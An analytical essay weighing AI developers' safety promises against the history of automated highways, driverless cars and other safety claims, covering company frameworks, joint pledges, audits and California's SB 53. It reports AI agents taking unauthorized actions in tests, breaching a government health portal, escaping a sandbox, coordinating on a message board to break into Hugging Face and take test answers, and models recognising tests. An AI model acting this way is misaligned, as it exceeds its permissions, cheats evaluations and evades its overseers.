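Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The pause came nine months after the company dropped the rule that could have required it. This is good evidence that the company's intentions have some effect on what it does, and that weakening a written rule is not always followed by weaker conduct. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and this one covers release, not development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's recent measures as first steps that it hoped to formalize. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and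 undesirable.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework drew criticism, particularly for a clause about rivals. The earlier limit for releasing a model was "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The change from medium to high is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating described a model with its safeguards and the new one describes what the model can do without them. The clause about rivals is a real loosening, since it lets another company's conduct lower OpenAI's standards. OpenAI had already addressed this concern in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep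 its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its terms of service and usage monitoring. It said the overall revision was meant to sharpen its focus on the risks that matter most and make the requirements for safeguards clearer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent comparison, found the new version much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. The reviewer still thought the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties and kept the 2025 framework as the foundation.

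Google DeepMind has mostly added to its safety framework. The original version, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, Google added harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained the expansion in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a way to stay ahead of emerging risks. The latest revision came out without a press release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called it an improvement overall but found the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgment.

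Some of Google's promises are worded so loosely that the company could hardly break them. In Google DeepMind (2025), it wrote that it would "aim to share information" with government authorities if a model posed an unmitigated risk to public safety and sharing would help the development of safe AI. If Google told no one, it could still say that it had aimed to, or that sharing would not have helped.

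Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the newest AI Safety Index judged that all three companies and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Companies that revise their rules before the rules apply will rarely break any, so a list of broken rules would miss most of this history. The revisions are at least public. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its rules in less than three years and publishes marked-up copies of most of them.

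### Scoring the joint commitments

Companies have also made promises jointly, so researchers can compare how well each signer kept the same commitments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, aimed at testing models before release, protecting them from theft and earning the public's trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and another joined in 2024. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a company could sign without ever releasing a model they covered.

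In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

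These scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of poor security, though it does show that outsiders could not confirm that most signers kept this promise. OpenAI's first place also shows how much the scores depend on which promises a study counts, because the 2023 compute pledge was not among the eight.

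At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. Before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks, three fifths of the signers. The count does not assess what the frameworks contain. Anthropic's new version is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promises because it no longer ties the strongest safeguards to a duty to stop.

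The nearest thing to a score for the contents of companies' safety frameworks is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development. A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. No company got more than a B minus for its safety framework, and two failed. For existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, the best grade was a D plus, and six of the nine failed.

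*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind on the American grade scale. The ranking is more useful than the letters, because the Future of Life Institute chose what to measure and the grades reflect the judgment of people who take the dangers seriously. An expert who thought catastrophe unlikely would probably give better marks for existential safety. The grades assess practices, so a good one does not certify that any particular model is safe. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The reviewers also flagged the industry's turn toward military work, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had once banned.

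The newest joint promise is an accord that six companies signed with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is too recent to have a track record.

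### The record in 2026

Some developers kept specific promises with dates this year. In February, Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an internal method that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to do so. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of rewards programs it had run from April to September. Hardly any promise about automated highways was kept early. But this promise was small, and Anthropic controlled all the resources it needed and judged the result itself.

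This fall Amodei also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. They had started work by November. Their access could let people outside the company check its property claims.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed cases in which their models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic's cases occurred in tests where models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. One happened because an outside tester misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model in a test of its own.

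Anthropic paused some training and, according to Fortune (2026), had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Safety experts told Fortune that they welcomed the changes but that more was needed.

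By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The cases reflect badly on OpenAI's models, but disclosing them is to the company's credit, and it would be unfair to use the number to judge OpenAI worse than a company that published nothing. Working out how often the agents misbehave would also require the number of tasks they carried out, just as Cruise's crash reports meant little without its mileage. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so 19 is a minimum.

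Some safety staff meanwhile resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) included OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

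Robinson's departure is more telling because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw to assess OpenAI's property claims. Resignations are limited evidence, since contented employees rarely announce it and two departures cannot represent everyone's view at large companies. But employees have information that outsiders lack, and they give up pay and influence by leaving. Some who stay are worried too. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Anthropic's risk report could therefore be right about today's models and still offer little reassurance about later ones.

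The clearest lapse in conduct was a late notification. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In 2023 OpenAI had signed the White House commitments, in which companies promised to share information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments set no deadline, so OpenAI could take three months without clearly breaking them.

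## Is the automated highway a fair comparison for AI?

The automated highway is a fair comparison for AI only as a guide to how promoters arrive at optimistic safety claims. It is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread or how much harm a broken promise could do. It also has little bearing on AI developers' promises about their own conduct, which make up most of what they publish about safety. No automated highway ever opened, so its sponsors never had safeguards in place to abandon.

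### What the two have in common

In both cases the promoters did much of the evaluating. The Transportation Research Board's committee criticized the consortium most for being both promoter and evaluator. Anthropic similarly sets the thresholds for its own models, decides whether a model has crossed one, and publishes its decision. But AI gets more outside scrutiny than the highway program did. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test models, although developers decide how much access these testers get before release.

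In both cases, people also calculated the benefits of systems nobody had built. Calspan counted the crashes that a perfect system would prevent, and forecasts of AI's medical benefits often have the same form. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A skeptic can answer that a new drug must also pass clinical trials, which take years. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials, instant discovery would shorten the wait by only a third. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that trials are the bottleneck but think the skeptic should also ask whether trials could be faster.

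AI demonstrations can be misread in the same way as the San Diego one. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) questioned a claim by Google and used it to argue for independent evaluation. A successful run proves that the agents managed the task once, under conditions the company chose, but it doesn't establish how often they would manage it or with how much human help, and the same was true of the eight Buicks.

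Outside pressures set many of the dates, including 1997, which Congress wrote into law. AI developers' forecasts are more exposed to the need to raise money. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. A company raising money gains if investors believe that powerful AI is close, much as General Motors gained from Futurama visitors who believed in the motorways it showed for 1960. One reason to give the AI companies' statements more weight is that securities law makes a company liable for false claims in such a filing, while nobody could have sued General Motors over the exhibit.

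### Where the comparison breaks down

Automated highways needed lanes, laws and cars to change together, and the first converted lanes would have made traffic worse. Most uses of AI don't face these obstacles. The first person to use a chatbot benefits without waiting for anyone else, and AI now reaches more than a billion people, mostly through devices that already existed.

A few uses of AI do resemble the lane problem. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospitals' attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI, and that these attempts often failed in real use. A tool like that depends on staff, records and procedures that the developer doesn't control.

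AI is also developing much faster. For 60 years, automated highways were always expected in about 20 years. In October 2026 Google announced a model, Gemini 4 Carbon, that looked to Mowshowitz like a large leap over one it had announced two weeks earlier. A forecast of AI capabilities based on the highway's record would already have been badly wrong. Highway engineers had decades to study safety, though they had no system to study. The speed of AI development creates a different problem for safety claims, because an evaluation can be out of date before it finishes, as Anthropic found with its slower laboratory studies of biological risk.

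The two cases also differ in who could stop the work. The Department of Transportation could end the highway program by not funding it, and the review committee published its reasons for agreeing with that decision. AI developers are private firms funded by investors and customers, and they keep deploying. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models is voluntary. Governments can still intervene, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways, but acting against a running business is harder than letting a budget lapse.

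The most important difference is the harm a broken promise can do. When the highway promises failed, the public went without a benefit, perhaps 1,600 lives saved a year on the most hopeful figures, but nobody faced a new danger. If an AI developer breaks a promise about safeguards, millions of people may already be using the model that needed them.

Let $q$ be the chance that a promise fails and $H$ the harm if it does. The expected harm from relying on the promise is then

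$$L = qH.$$

Even if AI developers broke their promises half as often as highway promoters did, relying on them would be worse if each broken promise did more than twice the harm. A historical record of promises can help to estimate $q$, how often promises are broken. But most of the disagreement about AI risk is over $H$, the harm each broken promise would do, and the highways offer no evidence about that.

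### Forecasting from a reference class

Estimating $q$ from past cases is a form of reference class forecasting. In a 1993 paper on risk-taking by managers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways to predict how a project will go. Taking the inside view means studying the project itself, listing its steps and adding up the time for each, while taking the outside view means ignoring those details and looking at how similar projects turned out.

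Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone asked one member, an expert on curricula, how other teams at the same stage had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own short estimate. The team took eight more years to finish.

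Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, collects the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it. For costs, the correction is

$$C_k = C_0\,(1+u_k),$$

where $C_0$ is the promoters' estimate and $u_k$ is the overrun that $k$ percent of past projects stayed within. Consultants applied this to Edinburgh's planned tram line in 2004. The base estimate was £255 million. Half of comparable rail projects had stayed within a 40 percent overrun and four fifths within 57 percent, which gave £357 million and £400 million. The city eventually paid £776 million for a shorter line, so the outside view was nearer the truth than the promoters and still much too low.

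A class with few members settles very little. None of the five dates that promoters gave for automated highways in use came true. If each forecast had an independent chance $s$ of success, the highest value of $s$ that five straight misses leave plausible, at the 95 percent level, solves

$$(1-s)^5 = 0.05, \qquad s \approx 0.45.$$

Adding the six missed dates that companies gave for driverless cars brings the total to eleven misses and lowers the limit to about 24 percent. But the forecasts were not independent, since several failed because of the same obstacles, so the true limit is higher. Including driverless cars also changes the conclusion about safety, because Waymo was late but still cut injury crashes sharply.

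### The comparisons the program chose for itself

The highway program studied other technologies before the consortium had got far. For the Federal Highway Administration's *AHS Comparable Systems Analysis* (1994), Calspan's team brainstormed candidates, and the leaders of its studies then rated each one from 1 to 5 for the lessons it might offer. The final list had 20 systems or groups of systems. Several were closely related to automated highways, such as carpool lanes, electronic tolls and airport people movers. Others included elevators, commercial flight, the American supersonic airliner, Denver's new airport, cash machines, typewriters and the finish lines of foot races, which have to clear a crowd without backing up onto the course.

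Some of the histories were apt. Elevators mostly hauled freight until 1854, when Elisha Otis had himself raised 40 feet and ordered the rope cut to show that his safety mechanism would hold. Officials also tried to reassure residents by testing the supersonic airliner's sonic booms, but the test had the opposite effect, producing more than 15,000 angry phone calls and over 5,000 damage claims. Calspan advised extensive testing before anyone showed a prototype to the public.

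The team also drew a lesson about schedules from the supersonic airliner, the Channel Tunnel, Denver's airport and an automated transit system in Morgantown, West Virginia. Political pressure over delays on these projects led engineers to take shortcuts, and they later had to redo the work. The team wrote that overly optimistic estimates "look good at planning time but lead to almost certain failure". Its report is dated November 1994, a month after the consortium started on its seven-year schedule.

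Calspan chose its cases for their lessons and did not calculate how often projects of this kind succeed. Most of the 20 were already in everyday use, so the list can teach a planner how successful technologies won acceptance, but it will also make success look normal. A proper reference class would have included dozens of abandoned transport schemes. Another study, *A Comparable Systems Analysis Of San Francisco's BART*, examined the Bay Area's rail system, which opened in 1972 with automatic train control. Within weeks, a control fault sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont. In the spring before the system opened, managers had fired three engineers who had warned that the control system was unsafe.

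### An airline promise and a Shuttle promise

Planners worried that people would fear automated highways as they fear flying. The Federal Highway Administration's *Summary and Assessment of Findings* (1996) warned that a few catastrophic crashes could make the lanes seem unsafe whatever the statistics showed. Flying is also a good example of a safety promise that largely came true.

In February 1997, six months before the San Diego demonstration, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate of American airlines by 80 percent within ten years. Lay and colleagues had passed on the same percentage to Congress for automated lanes. Airlines, however, were already operating with a known accident rate, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigated every fatal crash. They made about 10 million flights a year, so a rate of one fatal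 accident in 2 million flights meant about five a year, enough to show a trend. The *New York Times* reported in October 2007 that the rate had fallen by about 65 percent, to one in 4.5 million flights, which missed the target but still made flying far safer. The joint industry and government team that worked on the goal instead measured the risk of death to people on board, and put the drop at 83 percent by 2008.

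NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle were much less reliable. After the Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could not have supported the managers' number. The Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger's last mission, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 8 on the chance of a loss per flight. By the end of the program NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

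The table sets these cases beside the other records that someone might use to judge an AI developer's promise.

| Reference class | Record | Likely conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for automated driving, 1939 to 2019 | None of 11 met | Ignore the dates |
| Robotaxis with published mileage | Waymo: 82 percent fewer injury crashes | A late benefit can still be large |
| Airline safety goal of 1997 | 65 percent fall against a goal of 80 | Regulated industries can mostly deliver |
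| Space Shuttle | Managers' 1 in 100,000 became 1 in 68 | Developers may badly underestimate rare disasters |
| AI firms' 2024 pledge to publish safety frameworks | 12 of 20 published | Companies keep many easily checked promises |

Each row is defensible for some purpose. An AI company's forecast about curing disease belongs with the other benefit promises. Anthropic's judgment that severe, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" is closer to the Shuttle estimate, because in both cases insiders are judging the chance of a rare disaster from a short history. People will tend to choose the airlines if they want to reassure and the Shuttle if they want to alarm, so it helps to choose the class by the kind of promise before looking at how its members turned out.

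### What other writers take from self-driving cars

Most published analogies use driverless cars, which are a better match for AI than automated highways because they run on AI. The best known is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed, so they expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that adoption limits the speed of innovation because AI now has to learn by doing, and notes that "self-driving took decades."

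Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a response to the essay, attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to the need for field trials, which developers used to collect data for the next version of the software. Some problems appear only in use, like the Waymos that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another. *Lab vs. Life* questions whether the same limit holds across many other fields, which is the main point of disagreement. A developer can check computer code or a mathematical proof automatically and train on the result without field trials. In fields where checking is hard, the driving analogy looks much stronger.

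Other critics object to the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption will be slow where safety is critical but argues that the essay understates AI's impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* says it is odd to call AI "normal" when Narayanan, in an interview, foresees AI that company heads could consult on most big decisions. Waymo's history is consistent with both views, since a technology can take decades to become good enough and then spread quickly. The project took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the public, and its driverless mileage then grew 38-fold in less than three years.

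Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on capabilities. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a widening gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones such as research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They also now cite driverless cars as an example of harmful delay, because people resist them "despite their being safer than humans". The evidence supports that description for Waymo on city streets, but not yet for other companies or for freeways.

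Missy Cummings, an engineer who joined the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as senior safety adviser in late 2021, drew a less reassuring lesson. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Her clearest example is a Cruise robotaxi that hit an articulated bus in March 2023. The software estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected lidar readings that showed the correct position. She inferred that other AI systems would also fail in ways their makers didn't foresee, that they would need constant updating, and that many of them operating together would cause problems that one alone would not. She opposed a ban or a pause, but wrote that companies should not be left to police themselves.

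She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the rear-end collision rate of human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues later found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often. Events since then have given more support to her warning about fleets. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, a power failure in San Francisco shortly before Christmas 2025 darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed, and when the requests arrived faster than staff could answer, cars sat in the intersections. In 2026 Cummings told Axios that companies were still testing too little, and that using simulated data both to build a system and to validate it was "the ultimate in hubris".

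Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* responds to critics of driverless cars by arguing that a software fix can reach the whole fleet. An AI developer can likewise fix a model for all users if it runs on the developer's own servers, but not if anyone can download it, because nobody can recall the copies.

The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* draws the opposite policy lesson from Cummings. Two bills in 2017 would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. The article blames bad-faith arguments for their failure and says the delay harmed public safety. Waymo's later record makes the safety claim plausible. But state officials suspended Cruise after the dragging, and a national law that weakened their powers could have left its cars on the road longer.

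The underlying question in this dispute is whether deaths that would happen without an unproven system can justify putting it into use. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an objection from drug testing that a company running a trial of a cancer drug cannot skip the rules on the grounds that patients would die of cancer without it. He finds both sides compelling. With cars, the two sides can at least argue over the same number, because human drivers provide a baseline. A developer that judges a model unlikely to be severely misaligned has no such baseline to compare it with.

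## How much weight should a developer's safety promise carry?

A developer's safety promise is evidence only to the extent that the developer would be less likely to make it if the system were dangerous. A company with something to sell will usually call it safe whether or not it is, so the promise alone should barely change anyone's mind.

Suppose a listener gives a safety claim a 30 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that developers promise safety 95 percent of the time when such a claim is true and 90 percent of the time when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that the claim is true after the developer makes its promise:

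$$\frac{0.30\times 0.95}{0.30\times 0.95+0.70\times 0.90}=\frac{0.285}{0.915}\approx 31\text{ percent}.$$

The listener has moved by one percentage point. Now replace the promise with an independent test that systems pass 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. After a pass, the chance is

$$\frac{0.30\times 0.90}{0.30\times 0.90+0.70\times 0.20}=\frac{0.27}{0.41}\approx 66\text{ percent}.$$

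The weight of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. The table varies the evidence, starting each time from a 30 percent probability that the claim is true. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | How often, if the claim is true | How often, if it is false | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer promises safety | 95% | 90% | 31% |
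| The developer makes no promise | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| The developer promises safety, and false promises are costly | 95% | 30% | 58% |
| The system passes an independent test | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| The system fails that test | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| The developer runs three such tests and publishes only passes | 99.9% | 49% | 47% |
| The system passes, but an unsafe one can often recognize the test | 90% | 60% | 39% |

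A listener learns more from a developer's silence than from its promise, because nearly every developer makes promises. A published passing result is much weaker evidence if the developer could have hidden two failures. The last row applies to AI in particular, since Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Nobody has measured how often developers call unsafe systems safe, but a listener can still ask what a developer gains from a claim. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on it until security improved. That statement deserves more belief than a reassurance because it went partly against the company's interests, though a warning about a model's power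 can also impress investors.

### Seven questions from the highway record

A promise becomes more useful when the listener can find out what would make it false. The history of automated highways suggests seven things to ask:

1. Compared with what baseline? Urban freeways had about a third of the average fatal-crash rate, so an automated lane had to beat a much lower number than the national one.
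2. Over what exposure? The vehicles in San Diego covered thousands of miles, and matching the average American road would have taken about 176 million without a death.
3. Under which conditions? The San Diego lanes had no ramps and no ordinary traffic.
4. Counting which new failures? Calspan left out the collisions that shorter gaps might cause.
5. Judged by whom? The consortium was both promoter and evaluator.
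6. Due when? For about 60 years the public network stayed some 20 years away.
7. With what consequence if missed? General Motors lost nothing when 1960 arrived without the motorways.

The next table applies these questions to the estimate Congress received in 1996, Waymo's comparison with human drivers, and Anthropic's August 2026 judgment that severe, unnoticed misalignment in its models was "very unlikely".

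| | "Up to 80 percent" safer, 1996 | Waymo's 82 percent fewer injury crashes | Anthropic's "very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary Interstates | Human drivers on streets in the same areas | None |
| Exposure | No miles | 271.3 million miles | No count or rate |
| Conditions | Failures and intrusions no more common than before, mentioned in one passage of three | City streets with little snow | Current models, judged partly by tests they may recognize |
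| New failures | Left out | Crashes that involve contact with a Waymo | Considered, with defenses only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm |
| Judge | A contractor to the program | Waymo, using crash reports that others can check | Anthropic, with outside inspectors at work by November |
| Due | No date | Already measured, with regular updates | Next report by February 2027 |
| Consequence | None | Recalls and bans | Possible fines |

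The 1996 figure passes only the baseline test, and only roughly, because Calspan took its high estimate from Indiana crashes on all kinds of roads. No miles of automated driving supported the 80 percent, so a member of Congress could have found the problem most quickly by asking about exposure.

Waymo does well on baseline and exposure, at least for injuries, and it publishes enough for other researchers to repeat the calculation. It does worst on new failures, because it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. This is reasonable, since police records don't list untouched vehicles either, and counting them only for Waymo would make the comparison unequal. But if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash will not appear in Waymo's total.

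Some harms involve no crash. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today, which notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes on interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not run during the insurers' study. The 82 percent figure therefore describes injury crashes on city streets, not every effect of putting the cars on the road, though none of this makes it likely that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on those streets.

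Anthropic's statement fails on baseline and exposure, and no developer could easily do better, because there is no population of earlier models with known rates of hidden misalignment. Its wording also fits such different levels of risk that two readers could accept it and disagree about whether anyone should run the model. Suppose the defenses would fail 40 percent of the time if the model were misaligned. If "very unlikely" means a 5 percent chance of misalignment, the chance that the model is misaligned and the defenses fail is 2 percent. If it means 0.1 percent, that chance is 0.04 percent, one-fiftieth as much.

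Still, Anthropic named the conditions under which it might be wrong and said what might happen if it were, two questions that the 1996 report mostly passed over. A claim is easier to test when its weak points are stated, and Anthropic has to return to the subject in its next report.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer begins with one overall claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and supports each with evidence. Waymo's overall claim is that its driverless cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new version of its software and hardware before release. Crash statistics come later and help show whether the argument was right.

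Waymo needs both because crash statistics describe software that has already been on the road. They can't show whether the next release will be safe or whether the cars can cope in a new city, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation matches the road, but they are evidence about deaths, and Waymo has driven too few miles to estimate its death rate from crash statistics.

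A safety case lets outsiders challenge a particular step in the argument. One for Calspan's 80 percent figure would have needed the claim that nearly all equipment failures were harmless, and there was no evidence to support it.

A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If safety depends on ten separate claims, each 95 percent certain and independent of the others, the chance that all ten are true is

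$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\text{ percent}.$$

Backup defenses have the opposite effect, since harm then requires every one of them to fail, but only if they don't share a weakness.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI ran a test that depended on a claim of this kind. To measure how well its models could hack, it switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to take the test answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that the agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according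 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI's case for running the test safely must have relied heavily on the sandbox, which failed. With the filters off, the only remaining defense was for OpenAI to notice the failure. Someone reviewing a written safety case beforehand might have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed.

### Who gets to look

An outside evaluator helps only if the developer cannot choose what the evaluator sees. OpenAI let the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and their report contained much of what the public learned about it. But OpenAI limited them to activity from June 26 through July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy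 group, told Mission Local that the report was good but contained little about the company's organizational failures.

As in the invented example, the investigation was a good test of the claim about what the agents did in those 18 days, but it did not test whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A reader who saw only that independent experts had investigated could easily have thought it tested both.

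Access also has to continue as the product changes. A company's auditor returns each year and sees the ledgers as well as the published summary. Evaluators of AI models often get a short period before release, at the developer's invitation. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have access closer to an auditor's, though Anthropic invited them too and could presumably ask them to leave.

California has begun to set up a profession of AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit counts as relevant to the company's liability but does not settle it. The other law requires AI auditors to register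 and meet independence standards, starting in 2029.

Voluntary audits probably attract the developers most likely to pass. They would still help the public, because a refusal would then be informative, like the developer's silence in the table. But this works only once audits are common enough for a refusal to stand out.

### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns some conduct promises into legal obligations. National Law Review summarizes other provisions:

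- A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any significant change within 30 days.
- Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- The law protects employees who report safety risks.
- The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

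The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic therefore could not be fined for its "very unlikely" claim merely because the claim proved wrong. That is probably the right rule, since a company that faced fines for honest errors would say as little as possible.

A weakness of the law is that each company writes the framework it has to follow. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording, Fortune reported. The frameworks are still an improvement on the 2023 compute pledge, because the attorney general can investigate such a dispute and a court can decide what the words mean. But the law gives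 developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate, and it lets them loosen their rules as long as they publish the change.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to elicit that behavior. They thought it was unclear whether the attack qualified. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

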